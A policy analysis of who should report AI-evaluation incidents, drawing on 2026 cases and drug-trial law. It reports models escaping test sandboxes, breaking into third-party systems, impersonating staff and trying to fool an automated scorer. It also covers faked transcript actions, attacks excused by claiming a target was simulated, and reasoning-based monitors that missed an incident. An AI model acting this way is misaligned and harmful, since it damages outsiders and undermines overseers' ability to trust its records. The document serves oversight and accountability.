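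*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations may follow in December or January. Bloomberg's sources said the Commission wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. They also suggested that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If so, the Commission could act against a developer for poor precautions without proving that the developer had a duty to report the incident. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. The Commission itself confirmed only that it was assessing the two companies' replies.

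### Applying the laws to the Irregular incidents

The table shows how each law applies to the break-ins by Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models. The EU has two rows because the answer depends on whether the Commission's wider reading is correct.

| Law | Were the incidents reportable? | Who would report? | Did Irregular owe a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No, because they caused no known injury, catastrophe or deception of a developer | Nobody | No |
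| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | No, because neither was in force, and definitions shared with California would probably exclude them anyway | Nobody | No |
| EU AI Act, on its wording alone | Probably not, unless an intrusion seriously breached rules that protect fundamental rights | The developer | No |
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | Arguably, at least for the worst intrusions, if the research exemption doesn't apply | The developer | No |

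The fundamental-rights category could matter if the database that Claude Opus 4.7 reached held personal information about people in Europe, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. Anthropic has not described the database's contents in enough detail for an outsider to tell.

OpenAI learned about the test at Irregular on 29 July. On the Commission's reading, the Code's five-day limit would have given it until 3 August to report the test. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025, so it would have had only the Act's general duty to report without undue delay.

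The last column is the same throughout because all four laws define the reporting party by its relationship to the model. Irregular built the faulty environment, but it did not train the models or put them on the market. In drug law, a sponsor can transfer its reporting duty to a CRO in writing. SB 53 has no such procedure, so a developer that hires an evaluator to prepare its reports cannot transfer legal responsibility for them.

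### Evaluators may report, but at their own risk

An evaluator in California can report voluntarily. The reporting section of SB 53, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from the public as well as from developers. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so an evaluator's report could go unreviewed even though it might be the best-informed one the office received.

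SB 53 doesn't require such a report, so an evaluator that makes one could also breach its confidentiality agreement. PPD faced the same difficulty over the Ketek fraud.

SB 53 also does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for reporting a risk or taking part in a government investigation, according to LawAI's study of the law's whistleblower rules. A developer could respond to either by cancelling the contract or withdrawing access to its models.

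SB 53 adds two protections for employees. Those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they warn the authorities about catastrophic risks, and any employee is protected when they report a violation of SB 53. Neither protection covers contractors, although developers often rely on them for safety evaluations. LawAI thinks someone working full-time for one developer on a long contract could argue in court that they were really an employee. A separate company like Irregular could not make that argument.

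California's general whistleblower law gives an evaluator's staff some protection against their employer, but only if Californian law governs their employment contract and they reasonably believe that someone has broken the law. Someone at Irregular's base in Tel Aviv who reported a serious but lawful failure would probably have no protection under either Californian law.

The EU gives individuals who report breaches more protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors' staff, to breaches of the Act. Those who report need only reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and that the directive covers it. A technician who reported a hidden break-in could therefore be protected even if a court later decided that the research exemption applied.

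SB 53 nevertheless relies on outside evaluators. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and their transparency reports on new models must state how far evaluators were involved. But giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it requires no transparency report. The public may not learn of an outside test until the developer releases the model, and may never learn of it if the model is never released.

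California's newer laws deal with evaluators' competence and independence. SB 813, signed in September 2026, creates a voluntary system of state-recognised verification organisations, and the state must publish its criteria for them by 1 May 2027. From 2029, AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and reporting. According to Moses, neither law requires developers to be audited.

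The register may not cover tests like Irregular's. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's 2025 analysis of the bill, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, describes standards for audits under state statutes, while Irregular ran its tests under private contracts. If California makes independent testing mandatory, as the governor's advisers recommend, more outsiders will see incidents in developers' tests, and the outsiders' lack of protection will matter more.

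### Data-breach and computer-crime laws

Older laws still apply to AI tests, but data-breach rules mostly place the duty to report on the organisation whose data leaked. If the database that Claude Opus 4.7 entered contained Europeans' personal data, its owner might have had to meet the GDPR's 72-hour reporting deadline. American state laws also generally require the business that owns the data to warn the people affected.

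The victim can't report a data breach until it knows what happened. For the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July, any reporting deadline would probably have started only when they received Anthropic's message. Data-breach law is therefore another reason victims need a prompt warning, but it does not clearly require the developer or evaluator to send one. If the model copied personal data into its transcripts, whoever stores the transcripts may have their own data-protection duties.

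Prosecutors could also try using the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. LawAI considers this arguable, but a court would first have to decide whether a company can intend a break-in that its model carried out against instructions or by mistake. LawAI recommends that Congress amend the law to cover developers who recklessly cause unauthorised access through AI agents.

Such an amendment would give developers a strong reason to check a test's internet connection. It could also make them slower to admit a break-in, since the anti-hacking law punishes intrusions but doesn't require anyone to report them. Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which reduces this worry a little. LawAI suggests that regulators could go further and offer protection from sanctions to those who report, as aviation authorities do.

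## What contracts and voluntary standards ask of evaluators

No AI law requires evaluators to report incidents, so any such duty must come from their contracts with developers or from standards they have chosen to follow. The rules that developers and evaluators have published so far mainly cover preventing incidents and keeping evaluators independent, with much less on whom to tell when a test goes wrong.

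### Anthropic's practices for testing partners

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the break-ins. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), it announced that the evaluations had resumed under a set of practices. It had asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices.

| Practice | What the partner should do | What went wrong without it in 2026 |
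|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Allow no internet access by default, only a connection to the model itself, and verify this before every evaluation | Irregular's machines had a live connection that nobody knew about |
| Escape test | Have the model try to break out of the test environment under close human supervision | OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown software flaw before attacking Hugging Face |
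| Solvable tasks | Confirm that the challenge has a solution | A faulty prompt led AISI's agents to conclude that they could not succeed within the permitted scope |
| Written scope | State the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt | Anthropic's prompts set no limits on where the model could look |
| Live monitoring | Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, alert a human and end the run if it leaves the scope | Runs at Irregular continued for 10 hours or more with nobody intervening |

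Partners should also phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. The instruction still applies if someone leaves a connection open by mistake, which would make a claim that there is no internet access false.

Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical, because real attackers go online and a test without it would be less realistic. Anthropic's practices allow such access, but only after Anthropic and the evaluator have worked out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope.

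Monitoring may miss serious incidents. Anthropic tried out new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run, but these missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A partner may use either a set of rules or another model as its monitor, and a simple rule that flags any connection to an outside address would at least be unaffected by the model's reasoning.

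The practices don't cover what the human does after receiving the alert. The only other report they mention is the one the tested model should make if it escapes. A partner whose monitor caught a model inside a third party's database could end the run and fix the fault without telling Anthropic, its other clients or the database's owner, and still have followed every published practice. By contrast, PPD's contract in the Ketek study did require it to tell its client about misconduct, though Anthropic's contracts may go further than its published list.

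Anthropic could easily add such a duty. In September it said that partners must meet the practices before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards, so it can refuse access to an evaluator that won't agree. It also plans to keep refining the practices with its partners.

### OpenAI's promise and the confidentiality problem

OpenAI promised clearer notification and escalation as part of a review of outside testing planned for the weeks after 4 August. It said the review would also cover requests for internet access, the handling of login details and the conditions for stopping a test. It also planned to bring together government institutes, evaluators and other developers to work on shared practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published the outcome, so outsiders can't tell whether its evaluators now have a deadline for reporting an incident.

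They also cannot tell whether an evaluator may warn anyone besides OpenAI. OpenAI's answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) show that its confidentiality terms cover the results of pre-release testing, and an evaluator could reasonably read "results" to include a break-in that happened during the test. A useful warning needn't reveal much about the model, since the victim mainly needs to know when the intrusion happened and which passwords to change. But an evaluator needs to know before it finds a break-in that it may send the warning, because asking for permission takes time.

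Transcripts are the best evidence of what a model did to a victim, but they are harder to share because they also show how an unreleased model reasons. Irregular recommends that companies share them only under "a carefully tailored framework set up ahead of time". That would protect the developer's secrets and spare a victim from waiting while lawyers draft the terms.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their agreements with model providers and evaluation vendors require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and reach their own. The advice also covers incidents at vendors with which the company has no relationship. A large firm that buys AI services might negotiate such a clause with its supplier. The owner of the little-known website that shared a name with Irregular's invented company had no contract to add one to, so somebody else's contract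 would have had to require the warning.

### Standards about independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 ("Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations"). SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped develop it and describes how it applies the standard's main points, which concern access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparency and sensitive information. For example, SecureBio states publicly when it had too little access to judge a model, and developers may not redact its results to hide poor performance.

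None of those points concerns harm that the test itself causes. That omission is understandable in a standard meant to make findings credible, but a completely independent evaluator can still let a model into a third party's computer system.

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 by promising to publish corrections when it discovers errors in its reports. Under a promise like this, readers would learn after a data integrity failure that they can no longer rely on a result. It wouldn't necessarily help when an evaluator delivers its results privately, because a developer might already have released a model after relying on a faulty score that never appeared in a public report.

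The standard has critics even on independence. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard's employment check misses pending job offers and that the standard cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. That hope also gives an evaluator a reason to keep quiet about its own mistakes when incidents occur.

Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to embed evaluators, who could see more than other evaluators do. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems, so they struggle to judge whether the safeguards there are sufficient. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, calls on all frontier developers to let embedded evaluators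 examine their systems, practices and "any significant incidents of real-world harm". It also says the evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant business with the developer. That last condition could exclude a vendor that also sells its tests to the developer. The letter treats incidents as something for evaluators to investigate, but several incidents in the summer of 2026 began in an evaluator's own environment.

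### Channels between companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. They therefore had a way to warn one another before the break-ins. In May 2026 the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* called for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors".

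But the fault at Irregular, an open internet connection at a shared contractor, is not among the three kinds of information that members share, according to slides from the Frontier Model Forum: flaws in models, threats directed at models, and dangerous capabilities. A member could have reported the break-ins as evidence of an advanced cyber capability. The others would then have learned what a competitor's model could do, but they needed to know that their own tests might be running on the same machines. Irregular told them this in July.

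A year before the break-ins, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) described its members' practices for making outside assessments rigorous and secure. On 10 September 2026, its publication list included nothing about incidents at evaluators.

Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't explain what that means in practice. It also sets no deadline for evaluators to report incidents, so a developer that wants to meet its own reporting deadline has to write a shorter one into the evaluator's contract.

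Longpre and Appel's proposal in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) comes closer to solving the problem of shared contractors. They observe that researchers who find a flaw in an AI system often tell only one developer, even when the flaw affects others. They recommend a standard report form, legal protection for researchers acting in good faith, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone affected. The proposal is about flaws in AI systems, but the centre could also pass on reports about test environments. With such a centre, Irregular could have sent a single report in July, if it had been willing to tell the centre who its clients were.

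### METR's investigation at OpenAI

When a company reports on its own incident, it chooses what to examine. On 28 July 2026 METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate after a model misbehaves. According to The Decoder's summary, METR proposes that companies log such incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

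The next day METR agreed with OpenAI to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. It published the results on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. As usual, METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. The team could not query the internal model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

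The agreement limited the work to seven questions about what the agents did and why. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise and the company's plans for preventing a repeat. The team also did not assess whether the agents had used the message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face, which is what other organisations that may have been affected would most have wanted to know.

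OpenAI initially planned for the team to spend two days on its premises. The team's first two visits relied on about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the gaps in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the team back with a much fuller set. If the investigation had ended on the original schedule, its conclusions would have been based on less than a quarter of the transcripts it eventually used.

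METR could describe the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, whereas METR's private report had contained more than 100. In response, METR opened the public report with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR again edited with good relations in mind, because it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future.

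Despite these limits, the investigation led METR to conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The attack had previously looked like an attempt to steal the answers to a test. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which supports Anthropic's rule that evaluators should first check that a task can be solved.

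METR also found that agents had faked some of their recorded actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The fakes it found were small experiments and easy to spot. But transcripts were the main evidence in most of the 2026 incidents, and a reporting system that relies on them will work less well if models learn to falsify them convincingly. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so METR gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that the model had misled it.

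OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR did not see that report before publication or check its claims, so METR's findings don't confirm OpenAI's.

### METR's agreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's agreement with METR appears more generous. It runs for eight weeks, which the two can extend, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. METR may look at transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* adds that METR would be able to run the models, which it could not do with the main model in the OpenAI case.

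Preparing for the outside check had already led Anthropic to discover the January break-in, so expecting one can improve a developer's own search. METR will examine that incident along with the other three.

Anthropic had signed the agreement by 9 September, so the first eight weeks would have ended by early November if work began promptly. METR does not appear to have published any findings on these incidents yet. The terms Anthropic announced cover only its own staff and records, so METR may need Irregular's cooperation to establish why nobody there noticed the open connection.

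### Evaluators that report on themselves

METR has also had its own security incidents. METR (2026) publicly described two of them on 31 August, although no law or contract is known to have required it to.

In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models through METR's account. A researcher had left the key on a personal cloud machine, where a faulty app had silently switched off the login check. Over three weeks the attackers used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because it normally uses the models very heavily and, since the developer had donated the credits, received no bill for them. When METR discovered the theft, it alerted the developer and kept them informed.

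In May, METR accidentally exposed a database of unpublished evaluation data that was supposed to cover only non-sensitive models but also contained some sensitive material. An independent researcher found the weakness and reported it, and METR took the system offline and paid a reward. Attackers had also probed the system, but METR found no sign that they had obtained anything private. METR's account of the incident doesn't mention alerting, at the time, the developers whose material was in the database. METR did show the account to several AI companies before publishing it, and made minor wording changes at their suggestion.

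The account describes METR's mistakes candidly, but it appeared about five months after the theft and gives no date for the warning to the developer. METR considered both incidents near misses. A developer deciding whether to trust an evaluator with an unreleased model would want to hear about near misses in less than five months.

In both cases, outsiders attacked METR. METR also reported that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and it promised a more detailed update. Irregular had declined to answer a similar question in August.

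Trajectory Labs, a smaller evaluator, soon had a worse incident to report. In October 2026 it gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, as *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to break into its database and impersonated its staff. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the real one. Anthropic had warned its own partners about unsolvable tasks less than two months earlier, but it had no authority over evaluators in general.

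Trajectory and Epoch published accounts on the same day in November. Trajectory admitted a gap in supervision while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators should obtain informed consent before a test, monitor it actively and report on it fully afterwards. Unlike Anthropic's list, Epoch's proposal includes reporting.

Neely argues that Trajectory was open because it knew Epoch would publish. He also argues that voluntary reports like these will shape later regulation, much as insurers' rules for ships and electrical equipment came before government ones, though he concedes that two reports are little evidence for the claim. The pressure to be open also depends on the victim knowing what happened and having an audience. Epoch studies AI and was well placed to write about the attack. The two organisations that Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed the attacks on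 them, so an evaluator that kept quiet would have had little to fear from them.

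## Where the drug-trial model fits AI testing and where it does not

Voluntary reporting works only if an evaluator is willing to own up or a victim notices the attack. Drug law doesn't depend on either, because it assigns reports to particular people in advance. The case for copying its division of duties is an argument from analogy:

1. A duty to report should rest with whoever can detect a problem, judge it and answer for it.
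2. In drug trials, the sponsor and the CRO divide those three jobs between them.
3. In outsourced AI testing, the developer and the evaluator divide them in the same way.
4. The same division of duties should therefore work for AI testing.

The comparison is useful, but the division of work is less predictable in AI testing than in drug trials. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the drug-trial duties work because of how lawmakers divided them, but they may work mainly because a powerful regulator enforces them.

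### Who detects, judges and answers

It makes sense to give a reporting duty to those who can detect and judge a problem. Accountability is a poorer guide because lawmakers decide who holds it. American law lets a sponsor transfer it to a CRO but European law doesn't, so current law can't settle who should be accountable. Who has the records, the money and something to lose is a more useful guide. Motive also matters, because the technicians at Cetero who knew most about the false records had written them.

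Sometimes the first person to notice a problem has no connection to the test. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* collects notable examples of what AI agents do on the public internet, some written up by volunteers. One post from October 2026 describes what may be agents searching historical newspapers, but lists the model and its operator as unknown. Lawmakers can hardly require strangers to report such incidents, so someone has to be ready to receive their tips.

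Describing drug trials as a split between sponsor and CRO leaves out the investigator, who sees the patient. An AI evaluator usually does the work of both the investigator and the CRO, as Biotrial did in the Rennes trial.

In AI testing, the person who notices a problem can be on any side:

| Incident in 2026 | Who ran the test | Who noticed first | Who told whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models at Irregular | Developer and evaluator together | Developer | Developer told evaluator |
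| OpenAI's model at Irregular | Evaluator | Evaluator, after Anthropic's warning | Evaluator told developer |
| AISI's July evaluation | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator told developer |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Developer alone | Victim | Victim told the public |

In a drug trial, a doctor usually hears of an illness first, so it is easier to predict who will find a problem than in an AI test, where anyone with a copy of the transcripts can find it. A rule that only evaluators must report problems would not have required Anthropic to report what it discovered, so the duty should apply to everyone who holds the records.

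Assessing an event may also require both organisations. Irregular built the test environment and could trace how its machines got online, while Anthropic could rerun its own models, including an unreleased one, to see how they responded to evidence that a target was real.

### What a drug regulator can refuse

Published comparisons of AI with drugs tend to be about whether governments should approve AI models before release, rather than who should report a failed test. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) says that industry leaders and regulators were calling for stronger standards in 2023.

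In December 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* made a detailed case for an approval stage, drawing on interviews with 20 experts. The institute concluded that general-purpose models were at least as complex as the riskiest class of medical devices, and more novel. It also recommended compulsory outside audits and wanted companies to disclose incidents, including near misses, throughout the supply chain. The disclosure recommendation covered developers, deployers and users but didn't mention evaluators. The omission is understandable, since Anthropic, for example, began running cyber evaluations only in February 2025.

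The AI Now Institute (2024), which studies AI policy, was more sceptical and called broad talk of an "FDA for AI" a "blunt instrument". It argued that the FDA's approach suits finished applications best, because testers can check whether they are safe and effective for their intended use. A general-purpose model has no single intended use. This objection is weaker against a reporting duty, because testers can recognise that a model has guessed a stranger's password without knowing all its possible uses.

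*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) raises a problem that does affect reporting. Drug regulators can require tests and then refuse to approve the product. A drug company earns more from its newest products than from its older ones, so even a profitable company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. The agency also knows about each trial because the company had to apply before starting it. An AI developer generally doesn't have to tell the government about individual tests, so no official would notice a missing report.

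The FDA's record suggests that companies become less cooperative after their drugs are approved. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. Some of that research may have needed more time.

The power to refuse approval can also encourage secrecy. AveXis told the FDA about its manipulated data five weeks after the agency had approved Zolgensma. An AI developer that needs no licence doesn't have that motive for delay, though it may still worry about customers and investors. Where no licence is required, the developer usually has the most power over an AI test because it can deny an evaluator access to its models. It can use that power to make evaluators report, but nobody has the same power over the developer.

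Reporting rules also apply only after something has gone wrong. AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do?* warns that enforcement often comes too late to repair the harm, whereas review before sale requires the manufacturer to prove that its product is safe. For drug trials, the regulator and an ethics committee also review the test before it begins. If AI law copied only the reporting rules, it would omit this earlier review, in which someone might have asked Irregular and Anthropic whether the machines were online.

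Drug deadlines don't transfer well either. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving advanced AI models, says a drug's clinical trials can take as long as a decade in total. Irregular usually runs its simulations in two or three days. A report due within 15 days could arrive after the evaluation had ended and the developer had released the model.

A drug is also the same substance in every hospital, but Carpenter and Ezell explain that changes to an AI model, or to the software around it, can alter its risks and make it harder to combine data from different tests. For example, AISI tested models with their filters off, while the public used them with the filters on. Another tester would need to know the exact version and settings tested to judge whether a report applied to its own work.

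### Evaluators as a check on developers

A CRO works for the sponsor, which supervises it and audits its records, but an independent evaluator may have to publish findings that a developer dislikes. If the law treated METR as the developer's agent, the developer could claim the right to direct METR's work and decide what was reportable. METR already admits that its need for good relations with developers affects how hard it resists redactions, and a legal duty to follow their instructions would increase that pressure.

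An evaluator can have a duty to inform a developer without having to obey it. For example, the evaluator can tell the developer within hours that a model has reached the internet, and still publish a critical assessment of the model a month later.

Evaluators are harder to keep independent if the developer must answer for their mistakes. The developer will want to inspect the test environment beforehand, and might then see the tasks and train its model to pass them. One way to avoid this is to let the developer check the network connections and monitoring but not the tasks.

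When an evaluator reports on the model itself, it is closer to a hospital investigator than a CRO. European rules stop a sponsor from downgrading an investigator's suspicion about a drug, even though the sponsor runs the trial. The Ada Lovelace Institute went further and proposed compulsory industry fees and enough money for regulators to hire outside evaluators themselves. These evaluators would no longer need the developer's money, but the law would still have to guarantee them access to its models.

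### Strangers who never agreed to a test

People who join a drug trial are supposed to be told the risks and give their consent, and doctors then examine them. The owners of the systems that AI models attacked in 2026 had not consented, and they were less likely to notice the harm than a patient who feels ill. This is a reason to require more of AI testers than drug law requires of sponsors, especially to warn victims directly.

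The drug-trial rule on expected reactions would be harmful if lawmakers copied it unchanged for AI. A sponsor generally doesn't have to send an urgent report about a reaction already listed in the investigator's brochure, because the doctors in the trial know about the risk. After the summer of 2026, an AI developer could list break-ins among its models' known behaviours. Under the copied rule, the next break-in would count as expected and need no urgent report, even though its victim had never seen the list.

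### Few vendors and many clients

Constantin argues that if four developers had each lost control of a model, the break-ins at Irregular would be a story about what AI can do, but a single faulty test environment makes them a story about managing suppliers. The drug industry has long experience of bad suppliers. Cetero, GVK and Synapse each worked for many companies, so failures at each cast doubt on many medicines.

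Having few vendors could make reporting rules easier to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators can observe an industry more easily when it has a manageable number of firms, and the same should apply to evaluators. But having few vendors also makes it harder for a developer to replace one. Under the international drug-trial standard, sponsors should consider removing a provider that keeps failing, but an AI developer with a release planned in three weeks may have no alternative ready.

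### Five hard cases

These differences matter most when the developer and the evaluator disagree, or when one of them has something to hide.

| Case | What the drug rules would give | Acceptable for AI testing? |
|---|---|---|
| The parties disagree on whether an event was an incident | In the EU, a report with both opinions. In the US, the sponsor's view of the cause prevails | The European rule is |
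| The evaluator's own error caused the incident | The CRO tells the sponsor, which answers to the regulator | Yes for admitted mistakes, no for hidden ones |
| Confidentiality stops a vendor from warning other clients | No warning until a regulator traces them | No |
| The evaluator sees the developer hide something | The CRO tells the sponsor and may stop there | No |
| The evaluator is a state body | The body counts as the sponsor and reports to the regulator | Yes, if somebody independent receives the report |

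### When the parties disagree

Companies can accept the same facts and describe them very differently. A spokesperson for Irregular stressed to Martin that the incidents did not involve "a sophisticated cyber action", while Anthropic had described its model going to "extensive lengths" to publish the malicious package.

Such disagreements can last for months. When AISI (2026) published further findings in October on its July incident, it mentioned that Anthropic had carried out its own analysis. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. If reporting had required an agreed explanation, the incident would still have been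 unreported almost three months later.

There is good reason to count attacks even when the model thought it was in a simulation, though a developer might want to exclude them. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

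The European drug rule handles this kind of dispute well because the report is still sent, with both opinions included. Applied to AI, the rule would produce some unnecessary reports, but under it Google could not have settled the matter alone by calling Gemini's break-ins "mistaken identity".

### When the evaluator caused the incident

Under the international drug-trial standard, a provider should tell the sponsor about any incident that might affect safety or results, whoever caused it. This rule suits AI testing because blame is often shared. Anthropic accepted that both it and Irregular could have prevented its incidents. If only the organisation at fault had to report, a dispute over fault could have delayed the report by weeks.

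An evaluator that reports an incident has to supply evidence against itself. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action, and whether law enforcement had contacted them about possible computer-misuse offences. None answered those questions. An evaluator worried about lawsuits or prosecution might wait for its lawyers to finish their work before telling anyone. US drug regulations reduce this problem by letting a sponsor report an event without admitting that its drug caused it, and an AI rule could do the same.

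That protection would help an evaluator willing to admit a mistake, but it wouldn't expose one that hid a mistake. The EU's rule on serious breaches has the same weakness, since a CRO doesn't violate the rule by concealing its own misconduct from the sponsor. One safeguard is to give the developer its own copy of the transcripts. Anthropic had copies and used them to find a problem that Irregular had missed.

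### When confidentiality prevents a warning

Suppose a vendor discovers an unintended internet connection while testing one developer's model, and its contract makes everything about the test confidential. Drug law wouldn't require the vendor to warn its other clients. They might have to wait for a regulator to warn them, as Cetero's clients did for about two years. An AI regulator would also have no files showing which vendor tested which model.

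The vendor could still give a useful warning by describing only its own fault. It could tell its other clients that certain machines had been online between two dates and advise them to check their transcripts. They would not learn whose model had exposed the fault or what the model had done. They might guess whose it was, because few companies build such models. Irregular told OpenAI about its incident only a day before Anthropic published its own account. But a correct guess would usually harm the first client less than further break-ins would harm the victims.

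The conflict is more serious when the warning would reveal something about the model. In the internal test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had limited its models' network access to installing packages through a third party's software, but the models escaped through a previously unknown flaw. If a vendor had been running that test, other testers with similar software would have needed to know about the flaw, but explaining how it was found would have revealed how capable the unreleased model was. The vendor could have warned the software's maker without saying how the model found the flaw.

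### When the developer hides something

In the Ketek study, PPD met its contractual duty by warning its client about suspected fraud. A similar warning would achieve nothing in AI testing if the client, the developer, already knew about the problem. For example, a developer might announce that its model stopped attacking a company once it recognised that the company was real, when the evaluator's transcripts show that the model continued.

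If evaluators had a duty to report problems to a regulator, developers might invite fewer of them. A drug company can't sell a new drug without trials, so it has to accept the risk that a contractor will report it. AI developers have much more choice about whether to let outsiders test a model. An evaluator could also be wrong, because it sees only part of the developer's evidence and the developer's announcement might refer to another test.

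Lawmakers could instead give evaluators a right to report problems and bar contracts from removing it. Developers would probably object less to this, but an evaluator that wanted another contract might never use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended whistleblower protection for anyone involved in developing or deploying a model who raises concerns about health or safety. It isn't clear whether this protection would cover an outside evaluator, or keep an evaluation company from losing its client.

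A narrow duty is easier to defend than a general one, because an evaluator knows whether a developer has misdescribed the evaluator's results and can prove it without access to the rest of the developer's records. If the law later made outside testing compulsory, a broader duty would carry less risk, because developers could no longer avoid it by refusing to be tested.

### When the evaluator is a state body

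AISI gets access to models under voluntary agreements with the major developers, according to Country News' *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*. AISI is not the developers' contractor, so the rules for CROs don't fit. The American definition of a sponsor, which covers whoever starts a trial and takes responsibility for it, fits better because AISI chose the task, set up the machines and allowed internet access. The developers were more like a drug company that supplies a medicine for a university's trial.

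On this comparison, AISI was responsible for reporting the incident. It made several reports, although it had no duty like a drug sponsor's to do so. Out-Law News, published by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that AISI briefed authorities including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the day it found the activity. AISI also notified GitHub and OpenAI and published its findings. A drug sponsor would have had to inform a regulator with the power to suspend the trial, whereas AISI itself decided when to stop, how serious the incident was and what to publish.

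In August AISI announced that it intended to work with METR on an independent review and was still settling the scope. An invited reviewer only partly replaces a regulator, because AISI can influence what the reviewer examines. A state tester may also have good reasons for secrecy, such as protecting methods that hostile governments could copy. In that case, it could give a full report to a public body outside its own department and publish a shorter one, but anyone harmed by its testing would still need to know what had happened to their systems.

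## Proposed reporting duties for developers and evaluators

The table lists eight proposed reporting duties for AI testing, modelled on drug law but mostly with shorter deadlines. No government or company has adopted all eight.

| Duty | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the duties | The parties list every safety and reporting duty and name who performs it. The developer performs any duty the list omits. | Before the first run |
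| 2. Tell the other party | An evaluator that sees a model act outside the agreed scope tells the developer, without first deciding why it happened. A developer that finds out first tells the evaluator. | 24 hours |
| 3. Share one clock | The developer's deadline for reporting to an authority runs from the moment either party becomes aware. | Sets the start of the next deadline |
| 4. Report to the authority | The developer reports any attack on an outsider's system, successful or not. If it doesn't, the evaluator may. | 72 hours for a first report, 15 days for a full one |
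| 5. Warn outsiders | The party named in the contract tells the owner of each affected system what happened and when. | At once, and within 24 hours of identifying the owner |
| 6. Warn other clients | A vendor that finds a defect in its test environment tells every client whose tests may share it, whatever its confidentiality terms. | 24 hours |
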